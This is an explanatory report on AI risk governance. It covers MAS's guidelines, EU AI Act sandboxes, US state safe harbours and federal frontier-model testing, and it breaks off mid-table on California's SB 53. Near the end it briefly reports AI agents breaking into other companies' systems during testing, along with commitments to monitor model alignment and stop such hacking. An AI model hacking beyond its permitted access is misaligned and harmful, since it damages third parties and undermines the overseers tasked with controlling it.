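The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management cover every kind of financial institution, from banks to payment companies, and every form of AI, from old credit models to agents. The November 2025 draft had four main parts, covering oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls, and staff and infrastructure. The final text has the same four, judging by the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

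The board and senior management are responsible for how the firm manages AI risk. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that they should set a risk appetite, a management framework, and policies and procedures, with clear accountability. Setting a risk appetite for AI makes it harder for the board to treat a failed chatbot as the technology department's problem alone.

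A firm should have a way to identify where it uses AI and should keep an inventory of those uses. This can be hard because a bank may know about the credit model its own staff built but not about an AI feature that a supplier recently added to its customer-service software.

The firm then assesses the risk materiality of each use, or how much it matters. The factors include impact, complexity and reliance, according to Hogan Lovells' description of the draft. A tool that summarises internal meetings would usually rank low, since an error does little harm and the people who attended can correct it. A model that rejects loan applications without human review would rank high on impact and reliance, even if it is technically simple.

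**Life-cycle controls.** The ranking determines how strictly the firm should control each system, from design to retirement. Under the draft, the firm should check that the data are suitable and representative, decide how much explanation users and customers need, and test the system in proportion to its risk. Staff who oversee the system need the skills and authority to step in. The firm should also protect the system against cyberattacks and keep enough documentation for an independent reviewer to understand, and possibly reproduce, its results.

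Many firms buy their AI from other companies. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS also holds firms responsible for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If a supplier will not explain how it tested a model, a bank may therefore have to add its own safeguards or find another supplier.

Small firms do not have to do all of this. Under the draft, a firm needs the full framework only if AI is an integrated part of its business processes. Otherwise, it needs only basic policies. According to Sanganeria's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, a foreign bank's local branch or subsidiary may use its parent's framework.

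MAS leaves much of the detail to firms. The draft's provisions on testing contain nothing nearly as precise as the hypothetical 5% limit on a chatbot's false answers. A bank would have to choose its own limit and be ready to defend it to an examiner.

### What happens to a firm that ignores them

If an examiner visits a bank in November 2027 and finds that it has no AI inventory, the bank will not be fined, but the lapse may count against it in MAS's risk assessment, as with MAS's earlier guidelines. The examiner will probably want a plan for building an inventory and a completion date. Hogan Lovells thought MAS was increasingly likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections and thematic reviews.

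MAS has stronger tools if poor risk management leads to a serious failure. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS made it set aside extra capital, which reached about S$1.6 billion in May 2023. That November, MAS barred DBS from acquiring new businesses for six months. The case did not concern AI, and MAS was responding to actual disruption. A missing inventory alone would not bring a penalty on that scale, but it could count against a bank trying to explain why its AI had failed.

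MAS can also turn an expectation into a binding notice, as it has done with technology risk. One notice limits unplanned downtime in a bank's critical systems to four hours in any 12 months, while a longer set of guidelines on the same subject remains non-binding. A future notice on AI could make one or two checkable items from the Guidelines binding, such as the inventory, and leave the rest as they are.

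Law firms are already telling clients to expect substantial work. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but referred to "detailed controls which FIs must adopt". Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) similarly said it would explain what firms "will have to implement". "Must" overstates the Guidelines' legal force, but compliance departments that read this advice will probably treat them as compulsory.

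### From the draft to the final text

The clearest change after the consultation was to the timetable.

| | Draft, November 2025 | Final text, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All financial institutions | The same |
| General approach | Principles, applied in proportion to risk | The same |
| Oversight and risk management systems | 12 months to prepare | 12 months, until 7 October 2027 |
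| Life-cycle controls and capability | 12 months to prepare | 24 months, until 7 October 2028 |
| AI from third parties | One of several life-cycle controls | Also one of the four expectations MAS announced as key |
| AI agents | Covered | Covered, with a consultation on further guidance planned for 2027 |

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), MAS proposed a 12-month transition period because firms differed in how mature their AI risk management was. That reason could also justify a second year, since the firms furthest behind have the most controls to build. But the public reporting on the final text does little to explain why MAS extended some deadlines and not others. Xinhua, for example, mentions that firms can implement the Guidelines in phases but doesn't say why.

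The order of the two stages makes practical sense because a firm has to know which AI systems it has, and how much each one matters, before it can match its controls to the risk. But a bank may identify a high-risk system in October 2027 and have another year before MAS expects the matching life-cycle controls. Existing laws and guidelines, such as those on technology risk, still apply to the system during that year.

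Industry pressure may also have played a part, because the life-cycle controls are likely to be the most expensive section to implement. The published responses give only limited support for this. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities and capital markets firms in Asia, opened its response by strongly supporting MAS's objective of encouraging responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. Trade associations often begin this way before asking for changes, so the opening is weak evidence of what its members wanted. Tan notes that MAS also reported "strong support" from respondents, but this was for its principles-based and proportionate approach, which a firm could support while still wanting more time.

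The greater prominence of third-party AI is probably a change of emphasis. The draft already made firms responsible for AI they had bought, as did FEAT in 2018, so that idea cannot have come from the consultation or the March toolkit.

### The consortium or the supervisor's review?

The toolkit came from a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and others. Its main document, the Operationalisation Handbook, contains 17 recommendations, each with practices that firms can adapt. It also includes case studies from participating institutions, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published*. Four days later the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on safeguards for generative AI.

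The handbook came out more than six months before the final Guidelines, and its four sections closely match the parts of that text. From those two documents alone, a reader might conclude that MAS had adopted the industry's framework. MindForge had also published its first risk framework in 2023, before the bank review, so its members had plenty of time to influence officials.

The earlier draft of the Guidelines suggests that their four parts did not come from the handbook, because the draft already had them when MAS published it in November 2025, four months before the handbook. MAS presented the handbook as an aid to the Guidelines from the start. The Edge Singapore reported in its coverage of the draft that the consortium would publish a handbook to complement the proposed rules. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, later described the toolkit as something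 the industry had developed to help institutions apply the Guidelines.

In its announcement of the draft, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS credited the 2024 bank review and discussions with financial institutions. The review had described banks ranking AI by impact, complexity and reliance, and the draft used the same three factors. The review also covered oversight, inventories and controls on developing and deploying AI, in much the same order as the draft. Together, the credit and these similarities are good evidence that officials worked from the review.

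The bank review therefore probably did more to shape the Guidelines than the consortium, which mostly wrote the manual. But the two influences are hard to separate completely. Singapore's three big local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, all took part in MindForge, and the review of large banks' AI probably included at least some of them. If one of these banks had set up an AI committee because of FEAT or its work with the consortium, supervisors might have recorded the committee as good practice in 2024 and then recommended such committees to everyone. The "discussions with financial institutions" may also have included MindForge meetings.

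The handbook could have influenced only the changes MAS made after the draft. The extra year for life-cycle controls is weak evidence that it did, since any firm worried about the cost could have asked for more time, even if it hadn't worked on the handbook.

Veritas's influence is harder still to see in the final rules. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note on the draft, says that MAS intended the Guidelines to complement the FEAT principles, so fairness remains part of the framework. But the methods Veritas developed remain optional. The bank in the lending example could test for equal opportunity and find a problem, or compare overall approval rates and find none, and either choice could fit a principles-based guideline if the bank justified it. MAS wrote management practices it had seen at banks, such as keeping an inventory, into the Guidelines, but let firms decide how to measure fairness.

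MAS is taking a similar approach to AI agents. An industry framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime sets out how a firm could authorise an agent's actions, when a human should step in and what records to keep. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS made no commitment when asked whether the framework could become mandatory. MAS said it would keep developing good practices and toolkits with the industry while reviewing its own supervisory expectations.

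## What happens when a law creates the sandbox or names the toolkit?

MAS decides how much weight to give an industry toolkit. In the European Union and some American states, legislators have made that decision in law. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide an AI sandbox and sets out how a company can use its results. Utah created an office that studies AI through temporary agreements with companies, while Texas and Colorado made a voluntary federal framework part of a legal defence. The EU also ran a voluntary trial before it drafted the AI Act, and some of what it tested later became binding.

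### The trial of the European assessment list

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a draft list of questions that organisations could use to check their own systems. From June to December 2019, the Commission invited organisations to try the list and send comments, and more than 350 took part. The experts published a revised list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020, along with a web tool.

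The organisations were testing the questions more than their AI systems. They could tell the experts that a question was unclear or didn't suit their industry. Unlike the invented chatbot pilot, the trial did not produce failure rates that could be compared.

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are in Articles 9 to 15. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the seven requirements have a counterpart among these duties.

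| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duties in the AI Act | How much carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Most of it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Most of it |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance | Data quality; privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers | Most of it |
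| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data | Part of it; there is no general test of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Very little; voluntary codes of conduct can cover it |
| Accountability | Documentation, record-keeping and, elsewhere in the Act, quality management | Part of it |

The Commission named the trial as a source for the Act. In a February 2020 policy paper, it reported as a main finding from the feedback that existing law in many industries did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. All three became duties in the Act. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it said the requirements came from the experts' guidelines, "piloted by more than 350 organisations".

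This evidence is better than that for most of the Singaporean schemes, but it applies mainly to the guidelines. The experts settled on the seven requirements before the trial began, so the participants cannot have suggested them. The trial probably helped officials decide which requirements most needed legislation, and it let the Commission argue that companies could cope with them. The revised list is still voluntary.

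### Getting into an AI Act sandbox

Suppose a ten-person company in Lisbon is developing software that ranks job applicants and wants a regulator's opinion before selling it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* lets any company that provides or plans to provide an AI system apply to a sandbox if it meets the selection criteria, which must be transparent and fair. The company can apply together with a deployer, such as an employer that wants to use the software. The authority must answer within three months. Access is free for small and medium-sized companies, though the authority can recover exceptional costs.

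The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority gives guidance on what the law requires and helps the company look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the company has to mitigate the problem. If it cannot, the authority can suspend or end the test.

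*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities and describes two versions of it. In the basic version, the regulator advises on matters such as whether a system is high-risk. The extended version adds structured tests of accuracy, bias and security, for which the regulator would need in-house or outside technical experts. A company that has already tested its software might need only the basic version.

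The same paper suggests that authorities may grant temporary exemptions from duties such as keeping documentation. The Act does not expressly give them that power, and Ahern lists their inability to relax rules as one reason companies might stay away.

### What a participant gets

The Lisbon company leaves with an exit report describing what it did and what the authority learned. It can also request written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Both documents can help the company show that its software complies with the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the amended text, regulators and certifiers must take them "positively into account" to speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because an inspector can still conclude that the software breaks the law despite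 a favourable exit report.

The authorities also cannot fine a participating company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. But the company usually has few duties to breach while its product is still in the sandbox, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a system on the market or into service.

The protection may matter more under other laws. The GDPR applies as soon as the Lisbon company trains its software on real people's job applications. If the data protection authority takes an active part in supervising the project and the company follows its guidance on compliance, that authority cannot fine the company either. It is less certain that the AI Act can limit a regulator's powers under another EU law in this way, and a court may have to decide.

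The company is still liable under ordinary law to anyone it harms during a live test, such as an applicant who loses a job because of a faulty ranking.

Article 59 gives some participants one exception to data protection law. They can develop an AI system in the sandbox using personal data collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy or transport. The data must also be necessary for meeting the Act's requirements, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough. A hospital's cancer-detection system might qualify, but the Lisbon company's hiring software almost certainly would not.

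### How lessons reach the legislator

The Act requires each national authority to report every year to the Commission's AI Office and the board of member-state representatives on results, incidents and lessons, and to recommend changes to the Act where relevant. The authority must publish the report or a summary, and the Commission takes these reports into account "where appropriate". The EU's pilot regime for distributed-ledger securities went further by requiring the Commission to advise whether to extend, amend or end the regime.

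Exit reports would be more useful to outsiders because they cover individual products. But the public can read one only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see it. The Lisbon company can therefore keep an embarrassing report about biased rankings from its competitors, its customers and the officials in Brussels who might want to revise the rules. The annual report could still mention the problem in general terms.

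A company can also test a high-risk system on real people outside the sandbox, under Article 60. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan and can inspect the test. Participants must generally give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company doesn't have to complete a full conformity assessment first, so this route may suit one that already understands the law and wants to start selling soon. But the company gets no exit report, and the authority doesn't have to publish an annual account of what it learned. If most companies choose this route, the sandboxes will produce fewer of the lessons legislators wanted.

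The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extended the route to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It also lets member states set up their own frameworks for testing AI in products such as cars and aircraft, where separate EU laws apply.

Articles 62 and 63 help smaller companies whether or not they enter a sandbox. Article 62 gives them support such as training, as well as priority access to sandboxes. Article 63 originally let the smallest companies meet some quality-management requirements in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this to all small and medium-sized companies, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. The Lisbon company could therefore get some relief without testing anything.

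### The missed start

Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a note for the European Parliament, reports that in August 2025 Ahern found only Spain's sandbox in operation, while 16 countries had not announced their plans. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

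The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the Lisbon company's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The sandbox deadline and the rules for stand-alone systems originally fell on the same day. The sandbox deadline now comes first, but by only four months. If Portugal opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took the full three months to accept the company, one month would remain for testing before the rules applied.

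The Commission also has to adopt common rules on how the sandboxes select participants, run projects and write exit reports. It published a first draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The EU institutions' privacy regulator, EDPS (2026), commented on the draft in March, and Marcelin reported in April that the Commission had still not adopted the rules. The Omnibus then required the rules to cover more topics, including the role of data protection authorities. National officials have therefore had to plan budgets and recruit scarce experts without final rules.

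The delay matters because companies can choose between countries. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies look for the authority with the most convenient reading of the law. Article 58 may make this more tempting, since it requires the common rules to give participation in any national sandbox the same legal effect throughout the EU. An exit report from a lenient authority would then carry the same weight in Germany as one from a strict authority. Detailed common rules would reduce the problem, but Article 58 also requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible.

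Companies that would rather follow harmonised standards than enter a sandbox have had few to follow so far. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. An exit report may therefore be more valuable to the first participants than to later ones, who will have more standards to rely on.

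The EU is also encouraging sandboxes in other fields. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation with common principles. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, considers it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on a set of principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They accepted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which the AI Act's sandboxes mostly lack.

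### Spain's early sandbox

Spain announced a pilot sandbox with the Commission in 2022 and set the terms in a royal decree in November 2023, when the AI Act was still under negotiation. The decree required officials to consider how innovative a system was, what public benefit it might bring, how mature it was and how well the applicant could explain it. They also had to look for a mixture of high-risk uses. Testing such a mixture helps officials learn where the law is hard to apply, but they cannot tell from 12 carefully chosen systems how often ordinary products would fail.

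The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems in fields including employment, biometrics and medical devices. Participants assessed their own systems against requirements based on the draft Act, and officials advised them and reviewed the results. The decree allowed the scheme to run for up to three years. The Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published its guides in December 2025, so the sandbox work behind them lasted less than a year.

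Of the 16 guides, two introduce the Act, 13 cover particular subjects such as risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and the last explains a set of checklists. None is binding. But AESIA will enforce much of the Act in Spain, and a company that ignored its advice on human oversight would probably have to explain why. The guides could therefore work as supervisory expectations even if AESIA never calls them that.

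AESIA credits the sandbox with helping it write the guides, so the two are almost certainly connected, but it is less clear what the 12 systems contributed. The guides follow the Act's list of duties, and lawyers and engineers could have drafted much of the advice without a sandbox. An account of which participants struggled with which instructions, and how AESIA then changed those instructions, would be better evidence.

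The work was probably still useful, because the Act leaves many practical questions open. The *MARLA* paper points out that an engineer asked to assess robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues find no agreement on which thresholds would show compliance for properties such as bias and accuracy. Guides based on real projects can suggest workable methods before the standards are ready, though AESIA may have to revise the guides if the standards bodies choose other methods.

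### Utah's learning laboratory

Utah tied its sandbox more directly to legislation. A March 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory". Through the laboratory, the office picks a subject, studies it with companies and experts, and recommends laws to the legislature. The office can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement that limits the penalties a company faces during a test. An agreement can last 12 months and be extended once for another 12.

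The office chose mental health as its first subject. Chatbots that offer emotional support might help people who can't find or afford a therapist, but they can also give dangerous advice, and a company that sells one risks being accused of practising therapy without a licence. In 2024 the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The agreement gave ElizaChat a chance to correct certain violations before the state penalised it.

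In March 2025 Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots, known as HB 452. It has three main parts:

- The chatbot must tell users that it is an AI and not a human, including whenever they ask.
- The company generally cannot sell or share users' health information or what they type, and cannot use their messages to target advertising.
- A company accused of unlicensed practice has a defence if it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must cover the involvement of licensed therapists, testing before and after release, and what happens when a user may be in danger.

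The office's study very likely influenced the decision to legislate. The state had set up the laboratory to recommend laws, and within a year of its opening the legislature had regulated the first product the laboratory studied. But this timing does not show where each of the law's provisions came from. The duty to disclose has an obvious earlier source, since the 2024 law that created the office already required some licensed professionals to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. The limits on data and advertising address a problem that was well known before the study. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing health data with advertisers.

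The defence is the part of HB 452 most likely to reflect the influence of participating companies. ElizaChat's agreement offered one company less legal risk under agreed conditions, and HB 452 offers something similar to every company that meets its terms. The similarity suggests that companies had some influence, but legislators often give companies a defence in return for good practice, and therapists could have proposed the same safeguards. HB 452 also burdens companies, since it lets the state seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation and its limits on advertising close off a possible source of income.

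### NIST's framework as a safe harbour

Utah wrote the conditions of its defence into the statute. Texas and Colorado instead referred to an existing document, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST published the framework in January 2023 after workshops and two public drafts. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An employer using the Lisbon company's software would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out whom it could harm (map), test for those harms (measure), and then fix or accept the risks it found (manage). The framework is voluntary, contains no pass marks and does not lead to a certificate.

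Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, and NIST's framework was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company facing action by the state's attorney general also had a defence if it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and if it complied with the latest version of NIST's framework, with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent.

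Texas passed a narrower law in June 2025. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to do certain things, such as unlawfully discriminate or encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through feedback or testing. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework.

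| | Utah | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Mental-health chatbots | AI used with certain harmful intentions | AI in important decisions |
| Source of the safeguards | The statute | NIST's profile or another recognised framework | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent |
| Must the company find the problem itself? | No | Yes, or learn of it through feedback | Yes, or learn of it through feedback, and correct it |
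| Status | In force since May 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect |

In both Texas and Colorado, following NIST's framework was not enough to qualify for the defence. A company that completed every document but learned from the attorney general that its software was discriminatory could not use it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults as well as write policies. However, the Texas defence may have little practical effect because the law mainly punishes intentional misconduct. A company whose hiring software discriminates by accident is unlikely to need the defence under that law, though it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

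The reference to NIST also makes compliance difficult for courts to judge, because the framework calls for organisations to measure their risks but rarely sets a limit on them. Two employers could both follow it, even if one withdrew software whose rankings differed by 5% between men and women and the other accepted a 15% difference. A judge would have to decide whether the second employer had substantially complied, probably after hearing conflicting expert testimony.

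Both states also referred to the latest version of NIST's documents, so federal officials could change the terms of a state defence without a vote in either legislature. This keeps the laws current as testing methods improve but also exposes them to federal politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so a company in Texas could eventually qualify for the same defence by doing different work.

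Colorado's version never took effect, so it could not influence a case. Legislators first postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law relies more on notices, explanations and human review. It drops the compulsory risk-management programme, so companies in Colorado lose much of their legal reason to adopt NIST's framework.

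## Why have many voluntary AI schemes not become binding?

NIST, whose risk framework the Texas law relies on, also houses the US government's centre for testing frontier models. Companies have given the centre early access to their models since 2024, but no federal law requires them to. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these draw much more on companies' own safety policies than on government tests. Britain, Australia and Canada also had voluntary schemes, but their governments delayed or dropped the binding rules they had planned.

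### From promises to federal tests

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to President Joe Biden's administration, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The most relevant was to test models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish each system's capabilities and limitations. Officials got no right to see the test results or to punish a broken promise. They said they would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", write an executive order and pursue legislation.

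Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it briefly made part of the arrangement binding. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about it and report the results of its safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months. Congress had not passed a law to keep it in force.

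The government also set up the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would get access to major new models before and after release, study them with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not mention any power to delay a release or order a fix.

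In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that others had used regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These instructions made the centre unlikely to propose binding tests at home.

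CAISI kept testing, however, and in May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. But the tests were still meant to lead to what NIST called "voluntary product improvements".

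### The June 2026 order on early access

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking put pressure on the White House to do more. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the first, but BGR considers it scaled back, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30.

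*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include companies that run power grids or hospitals and want to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

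Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The president thus disclaimed a binding rule in the founding document, whereas officials in most of the voluntary schemes described so far left open whether one would follow.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". News broke on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of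 R Street, a free-market think tank, also saw a "de facto licensing regime" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, though OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about the model or wanted to stay on good terms with a customer. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger argument is that a company could lose the ability to sell a model without any public rule on which test result would lead to that. The company therefore had nothing definite to comply with, and a court would have little to review.

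### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials met the August deadline for the testing framework that the order called for, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it.

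Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from people familiar with the process and from other reports. It covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but her source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and a group of officials from different agencies will review it. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment and may have to limit its own employees' access. This would be a significant restriction because companies often use new models internally for some time before selling them. The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

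The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wanted it published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But officials later declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

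Secrecy blocks most of the ways a voluntary text can become binding. A standards committee cannot copy a test it has never seen, and a hospital cannot write such a test into a contract. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review.

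CAISI might have supplied a public version of the tests, but its position has weakened. The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA and did not mention CAISI. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them informally, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Lawmakers would therefore have little recent work from the centre to cite in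 support of a binding rule.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it that day as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name used in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The commitment followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during testing.

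Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four commitments by AI companies. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They will also bring in outside evaluators, and an independent committee of each company's board will review progress reports on the company's controls. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

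Signatories and commentators disagree about where the agreement will lead. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, while Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Both reports could be true if officials were considering contracts or an executive order, but the announcement didn't commit the government to either.

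Companies have agreed to do more under all these schemes than they agreed to in 2023, but the government has gained little formal control over what happens after a bad test result.

| Scheme | What it asks of companies | What officials may do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | Test before release, partly with outside experts; publish capabilities and limits | Remind companies of their promises |
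| Agreements of August 2024, extended in May 2026 | Let federal testers examine models before and after release | Study them, suggest improvements and inform other agencies |
| Order of June 2026 and framework of August 2026 | Offer the most capable models for review for up to 30 days | Decide whether a model is covered; help choose its first users |
| Joint Commitment of September 2026 | Maintain internal controls, outside evaluations and a board committee | No powers announced |

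### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 inspired the other two.

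Most of California's main duties turn something that leading companies already did into a requirement.

| Duty in California | Earlier voluntary practice | What the law changed |
|---|---|---|
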